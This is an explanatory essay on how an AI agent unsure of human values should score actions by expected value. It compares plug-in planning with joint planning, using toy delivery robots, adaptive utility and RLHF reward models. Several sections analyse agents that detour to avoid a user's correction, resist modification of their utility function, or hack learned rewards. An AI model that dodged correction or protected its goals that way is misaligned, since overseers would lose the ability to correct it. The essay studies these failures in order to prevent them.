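# Scoring an AI's actions by expected value when human values are uncertain: later choices and correlations

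## What the calculation is, and a delivery robot that shows why it matters

Value learning is the problem of making an artificial agent act on human values that it does not know at first and must infer from evidence. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) says the usual reason for wanting such agents is that writing values directly into a machine is very hard and a mistake could have grave consequences. Several researchers have therefore suggested letting the machine learn values as it develops, roughly as children do.

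An agent like this has to act before it has finished learning, and the standard proposal is that it should choose actions by expected value. The agent lists what people might want, gives each possibility a probability, works out how good an action would be under each one, and takes the weighted average. The entry on value learning at the online forum LessWrong credits the idea to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. Dewey's agent has a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single one, and the probability of each depends on what the agent has done and seen so far.

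The average is easy to describe but also easy to get wrong, because an action's value depends on what the agent does next, which depends on what it has learned about people's values by then. An agent that ignores either dependence will misjudge the value of a chance to be corrected, sometimes so badly that it goes out of its way to avoid the person it works for.

### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect reward. At each step the agent takes an *action* and receives an *observation*. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call the record of these a *history* and write it as a string, $a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_m o_m$. A *complete history* runs to the last step. The *environment* determines the probability of each possible next observation, given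 the history and the agent's action.

A *policy* is a rule giving the agent's action for every history of actions and observations (or, more generally, the probability of each action). It covers branches that may never come about. "Drive to the house, but turn round if the user says 'office'" is a policy, and so is "drive to the house whatever anyone says". The probability of a history $h$ under policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is a product with two factors for each step:

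$$P(h \mid \pi,\mu)=\prod_{i} P(a_i \mid h_{i-1},\pi)\;P(o_i \mid h_{i-1}a_i,\mu)$$

where $h_{i-1}$ is the history up to the step before. Half of the factors come from the agent itself. So no agent can say how likely a future is without saying something about its own later conduct.

A *utility function* gives each complete history a number representing how good it is. Writers on reinforcement learning usually use the term *reward function*, and often assign reward at each step and add it up at the end. Armstrong and colleagues define their reward function on complete histories, so it is a utility function in the sense used here. A *value hypothesis* is a candidate utility function for what people want, with a probability assigned to it.

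The agent's *posterior* is the set of probabilities it holds after taking its observations into account. In a made-up example, a courier robot initially gives even odds that a user wants a parcel at home or at the office. It then sees that the parcel holds a lamp. If 30% of parcels meant for homes hold lamps, and 20% of parcels meant for offices do, the posterior for "home" is $0.5 \times 0.3$ divided by $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.2$, which is 0.15 over 0.25, or 60%.

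*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring what someone wants from how they behave. In the early to mid 2010s, people expected to use it to align AI systems, according to *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher's look back at this line of work. The inference requires an assumption about how people choose, because any behaviour could come from a preference pursued rationally, a bias with no preference behind it, or a mixture of the two. The original papers assumed perfect rationality. The usual assumption now is that a person picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better options are likelier but mistakes happen. For example, someone choosing between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0 would pick the better one about 73% of the time. In an *assistance game*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement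 learning, a human and a robot act together and share one reward function, which only the human knows at first.

Finally, a *planning function* is the rule by which an agent gives each available action a score and picks the highest.

### The score

For an agent unsure of human values, the score of an action $a$ is

$$\text{Score}(a)=\sum_{u}\sum_{h} P(u,h \mid \text{past},a,\pi)\;u(h)$$

The sum runs over every value hypothesis $u$ and every complete history $h$. The term for each pair is how good $h$ is if $u$ is what people want, multiplied by the joint probability that $u$ is right and $h$ comes about. That probability is conditional on everything that has happened so far, the action under consideration, and $\pi$, the policy the agent will follow afterwards.

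Two parts of this formula are easy to leave out. One is $\pi$, the policy the agent will follow in its later choices. An action rarely determines the outcome alone. It opens some later choices and closes others, so the agent needs to forecast what it will choose. If the formula uses the wrong policy, the score is correct only for an agent that would follow that policy.

The other is the comma in $P(u,h)$. It marks a *joint distribution*, the probabilities of each combination of a value hypothesis and a history. So long as the policy itself carries no news about $u$, the joint probability splits like this:

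$$P(u,h \mid \text{past},a,\pi)=P(h \mid \text{past},a,\pi)\;P(u \mid h)$$

The weight on each value hypothesis is the weight that the agent will give it at the end of history $h$, when everything in $h$ is in. A tempting shortcut replaces $P(u \mid h)$ by $P(u \mid \text{past})$, the weight that the agent gives it today. That amounts to treating values and histories as independent. But a history in which the user says "the office, please" is much likelier if the user wants the office, and the shortcut loses exactly this. (The error it makes is a sum of covariances, a covariance being the average of a product minus the product of the averages.)

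The formula in Armstrong's post *Reward function learning: the value function* sums over complete histories and weights the reward functions by their probabilities at the end of each history. Armstrong notes that this choice is open to question, because today's probabilities look like a plausible alternative. He rejects them because the resulting agent would be in conflict with itself. It would maximise value under today's probabilities, but prefer that its later self not maximise value under the probabilities it has then.

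*Plug-in planning* is choosing as if the current best or average estimate of human values were the true one. *Joint planning* scores actions over the joint distribution and includes the agent's own later learning and choices. It needs no separate bonus for curiosity. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) makes the general point that an agent maximising expected return while unsure of the reward will act both to earn reward and to learn what the reward is, because learning helps it earn more later. The *value of information* is the size of that help, measured as the rise in expected value from being able to choose after an observation instead of before it.

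### The delivery robot

The clearest small example comes from *IRL and VOI*, a note by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the website Arbital. It describes an agent that finds the reward function that best explains the user's behaviour so far, then takes the action that maximises either that function or a weighted sum of reward functions. This method works when learning and acting happen in separate phases, with an expert demonstrating first and the agent imitating later. Problems arise when learning and acting are mixed, as they must be if people want AI systems that ask their users questions when unsure.

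A robot has to deliver an item from a store. It assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting the item at their house and 40% to the office, based on earlier observations. The reward is 1 for the right place and 0 for the wrong one, and nothing else matters. One route to the house passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the user sees the robot heading for the house but wants the item at the office, the user will say so, and the robot will correctly infer that the item should go to the office.

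So the robot can pass the user or avoid the user. Christiano supplies the probabilities and describes how the robot behaves. The scores that follow are illustrations calculated from his numbers. They assume that the user speaks up if and only if the robot is heading for the wrong place, that the user settled on a destination before the robot set out, and that the two routes are otherwise equally good.

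The first case is a robot that freezes its 60/40 average. It treats a delivery to the house as worth 0.6 and a delivery to the office as worth 0.4, now and in every future. If it also overlooks that it would respond to a correction, it expects to end up at the house by either route, so both routes score 0.6. Any trivial difference between them would then decide which one it takes.

Now give the same robot an accurate picture of itself. Avoiding the user still scores 0.6. If it passes the user, there is a 60% chance of silence, in which case it goes to the house (worth 0.6), and a 40% chance of hearing "office", in which case it turns round and goes to the office (worth 0.4):

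$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

Passing the user now scores worse, so the robot will take the other road, even if that road is otherwise worse by up to 0.08. Its mistake is in the last term. The robot will hear "office" only if the user wants the office, and in that case an office delivery is worth 1. The robot values it at 0.4 because it is still using this morning's probabilities for a choice it will make in the afternoon, after the user has said where the delivery should go.

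Suppose the robot uses the joint distribution but still overlooks its own response. It now keeps the two possibilities apart. Driving to the house is worth 1 if the user wants the house and 0 if the user wants the office. But the calculation assumes that the robot will drive to the house even after a correction, so passing the user scores $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$, the same as avoiding the user. The calculation includes the fact that the user's words would be informative, but gives that information no value because it assumes the robot won't act on it. The score for passing the user is also wrong, because the robot would in fact turn round if corrected, which makes passing the user worth 1.

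With both pieces included, a robot that passes the user then goes to the house or the office, whichever the user wants, so the expected value is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1$. A robot that avoids the user goes to the house regardless, for an expected value of 0.6. The robot therefore seeks the user out, and would accept a detour that lowered the expected value by up to 0.4, which is the value of information.

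| How the robot weighs values | Does it predict its own response? | Pass the user | Avoid the user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 average, frozen | No | 0.6 | 0.6 | Indifferent |
| 60/40 average, frozen | Yes | 0.52 | 0.6 | Avoids correction |
| Joint distribution | No | 0.6 | 0.6 | Indifferent |
| Joint distribution | Yes | 1 | 0.6 | Seeks correction |

Neither repair works alone. In this example, using the joint distribution does not help unless the robot also predicts its own later choices. Adding only self-prediction does harm, because a robot that was indifferent to feedback starts to avoid it. A designer who improved the robot's model of itself before fixing its treatment of values would therefore make it more capable but harder to correct.

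### Acting on the single best guess

In its simplest form, Christiano's recipe picks the reward function that fits best, here "deliver to the house", and maximises that instead of averaging over the candidates. The robot then scores a delivery to the house as 1 and a delivery to the office as 0. If it predicts its own response, avoiding the user scores 1 and passing the user scores 0.6, because there is a 40% chance that it will hear a correction and take the item to the office, which it currently considers worthless. As in Christiano's note, the robot would therefore take a detour to avoid the user, even if the detour lowered its score by up to 0.4.

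The robot is also inconsistent in how it handles its uncertainty. It uses the 40% when it predicts what the user will say but ignores it when it values the outcomes. A robot that was certain about the house would expect no correction and score both routes at 1, so it would have no reason to avoid the route past the restaurant.

Let $p$ be the probability of the likelier destination, and assume throughout that the robot predicts its own response. Correction is worth $1-p$ to a joint planner. A robot acting on its best guess will instead accept a loss of up to $1-p$ to avoid correction, so the more it could learn, the more strongly it avoids learning. A robot using the frozen average will accept a loss of up to $(1-p)(2p-1)$, which is 0.08 at $p = 0.6$, peaks at 0.125 when $p = 0.75$, and is zero at even odds. Averaging is therefore the milder error, at least in this example, but it never makes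 the robot assign the information a positive value.

The even-odds case also appears independently in *Value learners & wireheading*, a LessWrong post about a drone carrying a sandwich. The drone is equally unsure whether to fly to the customer's home or workplace, and can learn the customer's location for a small penalty. Learning the location would let it deliver the sandwich properly. But its current utility function rates the two places equally, so by that function, learning the location has no benefit that would justify the penalty. The post concludes that the drone has to evaluate an action by the utility function it will have after the action.

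Christiano briefly considers two cruder ways to stop the robot avoiding the user. The first is for the robot to ignore all feedback. It then continues to the house however much the user protests, and if the user might switch it off, it again has a reason to take the detour. With the frozen average and a user who switches the robot off whenever it is heading for the wrong place, passing the user scores $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, against 0.6 for the detour (again a constructed figure). The second is for the robot to respond to feedback but plan as if its values would never change. Christiano says it is easy to construct cases where this robot goes round in circles forever and achieves nothing. It also still won't look for information.

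### How far the pattern reaches

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove general versions of the two frozen-average results, for agents that can rewrite their own policy or utility function. The agents in these results judge the future by their current utility function. An agent that Everitt and colleagues call "ignorant" assumes it will keep following its present policy however it modifies itself, so it is indifferent to modification, good or bad. A "realistic" agent correctly forecasts how its modified self would behave, and it resists modification. The setting differs slightly from Christiano's, because the agent does the modifying instead of a user. But in both settings, an agent with a fixed standard is indifferent to modification if its forecast of its own behavior is poor, and resists it if the forecast is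 good.

Everitt and colleagues see the resistance as mostly good, because an agent that protects its initial utility function is safe from accidental damage to its goals if that function is the right one. They list value learning as a case where the resistance is bad. If learning works by changing the agent's utility function over time, a realistic agent will want to modify itself so that it stops learning. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a toy example that ends much like the courier's. An agent that optimises its current reward function, and takes into account that its reward function may change, avoids the user to preserve the current one and keeps gathering rocks.

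Armstrong's post gives a numerical example of how an agent's earlier and later selves can disagree. A household robot does not know whether its job is cooking or washing, and gives each a probability of one half. Cooking the pizzas is worth 1 if its job is cooking, cleaning up the mud is worth 0.5 if its job is washing, and each turn of activity subtracts 0.05. In one version of the example, entering the room with the pizzas sets the reward to cooking. The best plan under the robot's initial probabilities is to cook and then wash, which is worth $0.5 + 0.25 - 0.15 = 0.6$. But once it has cooked, its reward depends only on cooking, so it switches itself off, which is worth only $0.5 - 0.05 = 0.45$ under the initial probabilities. Armstrong calls such an agent change-averse. It assesses future reward by its current estimate, so it has a motive to keep that estimate from changing.

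There is a compact way to write down what the frozen average leaves out. In *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, an online exchange with Christiano about the home-or-office robot, Armstrong folds both value hypotheses into one utility function:

$$w = I_{\text{home}}\,u_{\text{home}} + I_{\text{office}}\,u_{\text{office}}$$

One of the two indicators is 1 and the other is 0, depending on what the user wants. The robot does not know which is which, but $w$ never changes, so the robot has no old standard to defend against a new one. Freezing the average means replacing the indicators with 0.6 and 0.4. The robot with the joint distribution keeps them as unknowns and updates its beliefs about them from what the user says. Treating what the user wants as an ordinary unknown fact is one of Christiano's two remedies. The other is to have the robot learn which procedures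 the user approves of, which presumably do not include dodging the user.

Large AI systems have mostly taken a different approach. According to the retrospective on assistance games, the default by 2022 was to train a reward model on human preferences and then use reinforcement learning to optimise a neural network against it, with no human acting alongside the machine. This is plug-in planning. Because the reward model is fixed before the optimising starts, learning and acting stay in separate phases, where Christiano's recipe causes no problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the alternative, treating the reward as a hidden variable with a probability distribution, as a future direction. It warns that maximising the average of a learned reward is not enough when the variance is large. In its example, a model that manages a computer network is uncertain whether the operator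 would approve a change of route, and the right behaviour may be to explain the trade-off and ask.

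## The case for acting on the current best estimate

Plug-in planning did badly in the delivery example because the robot could learn something on the way, which many systems can't do. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proved that if an agent will learn nothing more about what people want until it has finished acting, the best it can do is plan for the average reward function.

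### The average-reward theorem

Ramachandran and Amir's agent watches an expert and then must act itself. It acts in a *Markov decision process*, which has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function $R$ gives each state a number, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy here picks an action based only on the current state. The agent infers a posterior over reward functions from what it saw, using the usual assumption that the expert makes mistakes but favours better actions.

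The theorem is that the policy with the highest expected value under this posterior is the policy that would be optimal if the average reward function, $E[R]$, were the true one.

To prove it, fix a policy $\pi$. Write $R$ as a column with one number per state, $V^\pi$ as the column of values from starting in each state, and $T^\pi$ as the table of next-state probabilities when the agent follows $\pi$. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next:

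$$V^\pi = R + \gamma T^\pi V^\pi \tag{1}$$

Solving for $V^\pi$ gives

$$V^\pi = (I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1}R \tag{2}$$

So the value of starting in state $s$ is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights $w(s,\pi)$ are row $s$ of the inverse matrix:

$$V^\pi(s,R) = w(s,\pi)\cdot R \tag{3}$$

Each weight is the expected number of visits to one state, with later visits discounted. The weights don't depend on $R$, so they come out of the average:

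$$E[V^\pi(s,R)] = E[w(s,\pi)\cdot R] = w(s,\pi)\cdot E[R] \tag{4}$$

The right-hand side is what $\pi$ would be worth if $E[R]$ were the true reward function. The two sides are equal for every policy, so the same policy maximises both.

Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem in terms of expected loss, the shortfall from the best achievable value in each state. They claim it holds for a family of ways to combine the shortfalls across states (the $p$-norms). The result for expected value holds, but the proof supports the wider claim only when the shortfalls are added up. It relies on the average of a sum being equal to the sum of the averages, a rule that doesn't generally apply to other combinations, such as the square root of a sum of squares.

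An example from *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* illustrates the theorem. An assistant is booking a flight for Alice, who has asked for the shortest flight but usually picks cheap ones. One reward function subtracts 1 point per dollar and 9 per hour, and the other subtracts 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. If we assume for illustration that the two are equally likely to be right, the average reward function subtracts 5 points per dollar and 5 per hour.

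| Flight | Score if Alice wants speed | Score if Alice wants to save money | Score under the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| 2 dollars, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| 6 dollars, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| 9 dollars, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

The 2-dollar flight scores highest under the average reward function, though it isn't the best option under either hypothesis. If the assistant has to book now and can't ask, that flight is the right choice. Picking one hypothesis and acting on it would give an expected score of −50.

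Ramachandran and Amir also compared their method with an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell, which returns a single reward function, on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states. The simulated experts were good but not perfect. Ramachandran and Amir's method lost substantially less value. This is evidence for using the whole posterior instead of one guess, but not for or against joint planning, because neither method could learn while acting.

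### Where each condition enters the proof

Line 1 uses a single table of probabilities, $T^\pi$, for every reward function. Two conditions are packed into that.

One assumption is that the agent learns nothing more about the reward while it acts. Suppose it could hear the user speak and choose its actions accordingly. The state would then include whether the user has said "office". The chance of reaching a state where the user has said it would depend on what the user wants, so each reward function would need its own table.

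The other is that rewards are independent of the dynamics. If users who want office deliveries tend to work where robots get stuck in traffic, the table again varies with the reward function, even though the robot has learned nothing. (Later sections cover what this dependence does to a score.)

In both cases, line 4 fails because the weights now vary with $R$ and can't be taken out of the average. The score of 0.52 that made the delivery robot avoid its user comes from applying line 4 anyway. This multiplies the average chance of each destination by that destination's average reward, even though the chance depends on what the user wants.

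The last condition is that the reward functions share a common scale, which is needed for $E[R]$ in line 4. Multiplying a reward function by 10 doesn't change which behaviour it favours, but it does change the average. If the reward function for speed subtracted 10 points per dollar and 90 per hour, the assistant would still have the same two hypotheses about what Alice wants, but the average would now favour the 9-dollar flight. Ramachandran and Amir's model gets its scale from a parameter for how reliably the expert picks good actions. Doubling that parameter and halving every reward would predict the same behaviour, so the data alone can't determine the units.

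### Why the method is attractive

Plug-in planning takes less computation than joint planning. Once the agent has the average reward function, it only has to solve one ordinary planning problem, for which standard methods exist. A joint planner needs a choice for every history it might see, and with two possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are over a million histories. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof wanted to test the reward distributions from *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) in a planner that maximises expected reward under uncertainty. The available methods needed too much computation and only worked in environments where the agent had no need to keep its options open, so the paper studies learning and option-keeping separately.

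The method also lets designers finish learning before the agent starts acting. They can collect as much evidence as they like, and the benefit of learning more during the task shrinks as the estimate improves. A delivery robot that is already 99% sure of the destination can gain only 0.01 from a correction. A designer might reasonably give that up for a simpler system, provided the robot doesn't go out of its way to avoid the user.

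A fixed estimate is also easier to test. Designers can compare it with human judgments kept out of training, then test the finished policy before release, knowing its objective won't change afterwards. They need to test both the estimate and the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a high score from a learned reward isn't enough, and recommends checking the final system with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

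### Training language models against a fixed reward model

The plug-in training of large AI systems described earlier is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is still a standard way to train language models. The reward model gives each reply a single score without indicating how reliable it is, as Pan, Yang and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026). Training usually also subtracts a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model.

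For a single reply, most of the theorem's conditions hold. Writing a word adds it to the text, so the dynamics are known. They are also deterministic, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026). Nobody interrupts the reply to correct it. If developers train several reward models on a common scale and treat them as a posterior, the theorem implies that they should train the AI on the models' average score. The penalty for drift doesn't change this, because it doesn't depend on the reward.

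In practice, though, developers often use one reward model that is a best guess, not an average over a posterior. Training then searches for replies with high scores, and some replies score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) attributes this problem to an objective that is "first estimated from data and then optimized adaptively". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward grows as optimisation gets stronger, and that this happens across training methods and model sizes.

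Pan and colleagues give an example of four replies to a request for a "brief and practical tip". A good reply scores 8. A long one, full of bold type and buzzwords, scores 20, although the reward model has no sound basis for judging it. The average score of the four is 9, and training pushes each reply up or down according to how far its score is above or below that average. The good reply therefore gets a small push down (−0.15) and the bad one a large push up (+1.66).

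This weakens the practical case for plug-in planning, because errors in the posterior matter more under strong optimisation. It does not contradict the theorem, which ranks policies by the agent's own posterior and guarantees nothing if that posterior is wrong.

### Lowering the score when the reward is uncertain

A common remedy is to keep the plug-in method but mark down anything whose reward is uncertain. Developers often measure the uncertainty by training several reward models and seeing how much they disagree, as the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes. Hahami and colleagues show that several existing rules are special cases of one formula:

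$$\tilde r = -\beta\log E\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right] \approx \mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean reward, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $\beta$ sets how cautious the rule is. The approximation is exact for a normal distribution. As $\beta$ grows, the formula approaches the mean, and as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the lowest score from any reward model. Their paper is purely theoretical. They also point out that the penalty is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate it uses, and that reward models trained in similar ways can share mistakes.

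*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies the same caution to choosing among several replies drafted by a system. The system picks the reply with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward, and the paper proves that the shortfall from the best choice shrinks with the square root of the amount of data.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tests a penalty in use. The agent has five separate estimates of each action's value, and three simulated annotators also rate the rewards. With the settings Singha used, an action's score is

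$$\frac{\mu}{1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the five estimates, $\sigma_m$ is their standard deviation, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings. The main test is a 10-by-10 grid where the goal pays 10 and three traps pay 4 each, although the traps are bad by the true objective. Over the last 100 training episodes, a standard agent visited the traps 4,289.5 times on average and the penalised agent 274 times, a drop of 93.6%. On a smaller grid, merely measuring both kinds of uncertainty did little, cutting trap visits from 16.2 to 13.5. Using them to lower the scores brought visits down to about zero.

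These results need some caution. One of the simulated annotators is five times noisier on the traps than elsewhere, so the uncertainty marks the traps by design. Real annotators might agree on a bad rating, and then there would be no disagreement to flag it. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Another table gives 10 trap visits for the same large grid and number of episodes, against 141 for the baseline, which is still a drop of over 90%. On the smaller grid, the agent's true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0, which is the return an agent would get by taking 40 steps at −0.1 each and never reaching the goal. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true return, but the stated returns of 9.1 and −4.0 are 13.1 apart. The experiment shows that a penalty can keep an agent away from rewards flagged as doubtful, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent then does the job well.

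Penalising uncertainty is also different from planning to resolve it. In a constructed example, the delivery robot can leave the item in a locker, which is worth 0.5 whatever the user wants. Delivering to the house is worth 0.6 on average, so a robot using the plain average would choose the house. But a house delivery has a variance of 0.24, so Hahami and colleagues' approximation with $\beta = 1$ lowers its score to 0.48, and the robot uses the locker instead. A joint planner goes past the user, finds out where the item should go, and gets 1.

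If the robot's probabilities are right, the penalty has reduced its expected value by 0.1. This may be a good trade if the probabilities are unreliable or there is nobody to ask. But the penalty only subtracts, so it never gives the robot a reason to find out more. Hahami and colleagues mention one system that resolves uncertainty by sending hard cases to a stronger AI judge. The training procedure controls when this happens, and the model in training doesn't have to plan for it.

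### Agents that learn on the job

The main objection to plug-in planning is that deployed agents can't put off acting until they have finished learning. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* calls learning first and acting later unrealistic for a household robot. We would be unhappy if it had to learn how we want the walls painted before it would bake a cake. The robot has to start work while keeping its options open for when it knows more. In the flight example, the assistant should ask Alice before booking, because asking would get her a flight worth −18 whichever hypothesis is true, while the best booking without asking has an expected value of −35.

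Defenders can reply that developers can retrain the agent between deployments by collecting what users said, updating the reward model, and releasing a new version. Learning and acting then stay in separate, alternating phases. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes something similar within training. The reward model was trained only on replies from the starting model, so it becomes less accurate as training changes what the language model writes. Even unlimited data of the original kind may not fix this. The paper proposes alternating between retraining the reward model, with more weight on the kinds of replies that the current language model gives, and updating the language model several times.

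Retraining helps with errors that show up across many users and do little harm in the meantime. It comes too late for actions that are hard to undo, such as booking Alice's flight.

It also depends on what the deployed agent happens to record. A delivery robot that takes the other road to avoid its user receives no corrections, so the logs of a thousand deliveries may contain nothing to learn from. Developers can make up for this by surveying users or testing the robot on cases they think it gets wrong, but they then have to work out the value of information themselves and know which questions are worth asking.

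Even with a frozen reward model, an assistant can learn more about what the user wants during a task. For example, it might read a user's objection halfway through and change course. Its later actions then depend on evidence about the reward, so the theorem no longer guarantees that planning for the average is best.

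## The case for treating human values as an unknown fact

Joint planning suits an agent that will learn more about what people want while it is still acting. Its goal is always to do whatever people in fact want, and only its beliefs about what would achieve that goal change. In the 1970s, economists worked out a version of this idea for people who don't yet know their own tastes.

### Adaptive utility

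Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot introduced the theory of *adaptive utility* in 1975. Standard decision theory assumes people know how much they would like every outcome. Houlding (2008) argues in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* that if this were true, nobody would need to test-drive a car, and companies would have no reason to give out free samples. Houlding's running example is a shopper choosing fruit for lunch, who has eaten many apples but never a banana.

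The theory uses a parameter $\theta$ for the shopper's true tastes. Each value of $\theta$ comes with its own utility function $u(r\mid\theta)$ and a probability, so it plays the role of a value hypothesis. The adaptive utility of an outcome $r$ is the average:

$$u_a(r)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,u(r\mid\theta)$$

The shopper can't choose $\theta$, and eating a banana doesn't change it. Eating the banana only changes the probabilities, by Bayes' rule, and therefore the average.

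For a single decision, Houlding notes, this gives the same answer as treating the average utility function as the true one, which agrees with Ramachandran and Amir's theorem. The two approaches differ when there are several decisions in a row. In a constructed version of the example, an apple is worth 0.6 to the shopper, and a banana is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. If the shopper buys fruit only once, the apple is the better choice, because the banana is worth 0.5 on average. Over two days, the shopper should start with the banana, which gives an average total of 1.3, compared with 1.2 for two apples. The banana contributes 0.5 on the first day. On the second day, the shopper buys another if the first was good and an apple if it wasn't, which adds $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$.

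Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe this kind of exploration as an investment that yields information. Houlding reports some evidence that people behave this way, from a study by Erdem and Keane of laundry detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers consider what a purchase will teach them fit the data slightly better than one in which they buy whatever looks best now. The case for joint planning doesn't depend on this result, because the theory is about how an agent should choose.

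Adaptive utility, like plug-in planning, needs the value hypotheses to share a common scale. Houlding calls utility functions *commensurable* if it is meaningful to compare an outcome under one set of tastes with an outcome under another. The test is a hypothetical gamble over both the outcome and the tastes. For example, the shopper would have to say what chance of "a banana, and I love bananas" is as good as "an apple, and I quite like apples" for certain. Boutilier's earlier approach assumes that the best and worst outcomes are the same under every hypothesis, so that they can be given utilities of 1 and 0. This fails in the delivery example if the only outcomes are the house and the office, because the best outcome under one hypothesis is the worst under the other. Houlding's construction doesn't need Boutilier's assumption, but it still relies on someone being able to answer questions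 about gambles over both outcomes and tastes.

### Dewey's value learner

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* starts from the concern that a very capable reinforcement learning agent would often work against what people want, because it maximises expected reward, which people don't value for its own sake. Dewey instead proposes an agent that can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, including one that represents other people's values, provided its designers specify what counts as evidence about that function.

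At each step, the agent chooses

$$a^*=\arg\max_a \sum_h P(h\mid\text{past},a)\sum_u P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

This is the joint planner's score again. The agent's later policy doesn't appear as a separate symbol, but it helps to determine $P(h\mid\text{past},a)$.

The inner sum depends only on $h$, so it can have its own name:

$$U(h)=\sum_u P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

*Value learners & wireheading* points out that an agent whose utility function changes with its history in fact has just one utility function, defined on histories. Designers fix this function, $U$, before the agent acts. The agent may be 60% sure of the house in the morning and certain of the office by lunchtime, but $U$ gives every complete history the same number at both times.

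If the weights depended only on the past, the agent's earlier and later selves would again conflict in the way Armstrong describes. Weighting by the complete history avoids this, because that history already includes what the agent will have observed by lunchtime. The morning agent and the lunchtime agent therefore rank complete histories the same way.

The drone that can check whether its customer is at home or at work illustrates the difference. Suppose the two are equally likely, a delivery to the right place is worth 1, one to the wrong place is worth 0, and checking subtracts 0.1. If the drone checks, there are two possible histories. It hears "home" and flies home, or it hears "work" and flies to work.

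| Plan | Score with weights from the whole history | Score with today's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fly home without checking | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Check, then fly to where the customer is | 0.9 | 0.4 |

By the end of either history in the second row, the drone knows where the customer is, so the delivery is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. With today's weights, the same delivery is worth only 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

Designers who use Dewey's formula still have to write $P(u\mid h)$, the rule for what counts as evidence. A user's silence could mean approval or that the user isn't looking, and Bayes' rule can't settle which without a model of how people behave. A bad rule may also let the agent shift weight towards values that are easy to satisfy, which Armstrong calls motivated value selection.

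### The same treatment as any other information

Christiano's remedy for the delivery robot is to treat what the user wants as an ordinary unknown fact, which leads to the same formula. His main point in the note on Arbital is that the robot then computes the right value of information about human values without extra machinery, because the planner treats it like information about anything else.

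Two hypothetical couriers show what he means. One knows its user will be at home but doesn't know whether the user wants the parcel there or at the office. The other knows its user wants the parcel wherever the user will be, but doesn't know where that is. Both think there is a 60% probability that home is the right place to deliver, and both can find out by passing the restaurant. The first courier is uncertain about values and the second about the world. But their tables of probabilities and payoffs are identical, so a planner will send both past the restaurant and accept the same detour to get there.

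The strongest argument for joint planning is that it can draw on decades of research on planning with hidden facts. Joint planning also spares designers from having to manually set a bonus for asking questions. If they set the bonus too high, the robot would keep asking about things that made no difference.

The comparison assumes that there is a fact to find out. Houlding's shopper has fixed but unknown tastes, and the value learner assumes that one of its utility functions is right throughout. But real preferences can change. Houlding thinks that most fads come from changes in what people like, rather than from people learning what they liked all along, and reviews other researchers' theories in which the utility function evolves. A joint planner can handle some changes with hypotheses about sequences of preferences, such as "wants the parcel at home today and at the office from Monday".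 However, it also needs a rule for whether today's or next week's preferences count, and it can't learn that rule from observation.

Christiano also says his solution is relatively easy to implement in simple domains, but becomes more complicated and "much more philosophically subtle" when the robot can't compute the posterior. The solution also requires some way to combine different candidate values.

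### Assistance games

The value learner treats people as a source of evidence. In an assistance game, the person also makes choices, knowing that the robot is trying to help.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) writes the shared reward as $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ is the human's action, $a^R$ is the robot's action, and $\theta$ is a parameter that only the human sees. The robot's fixed objective is to get reward for the human. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, and should not start wanting coffee for itself.

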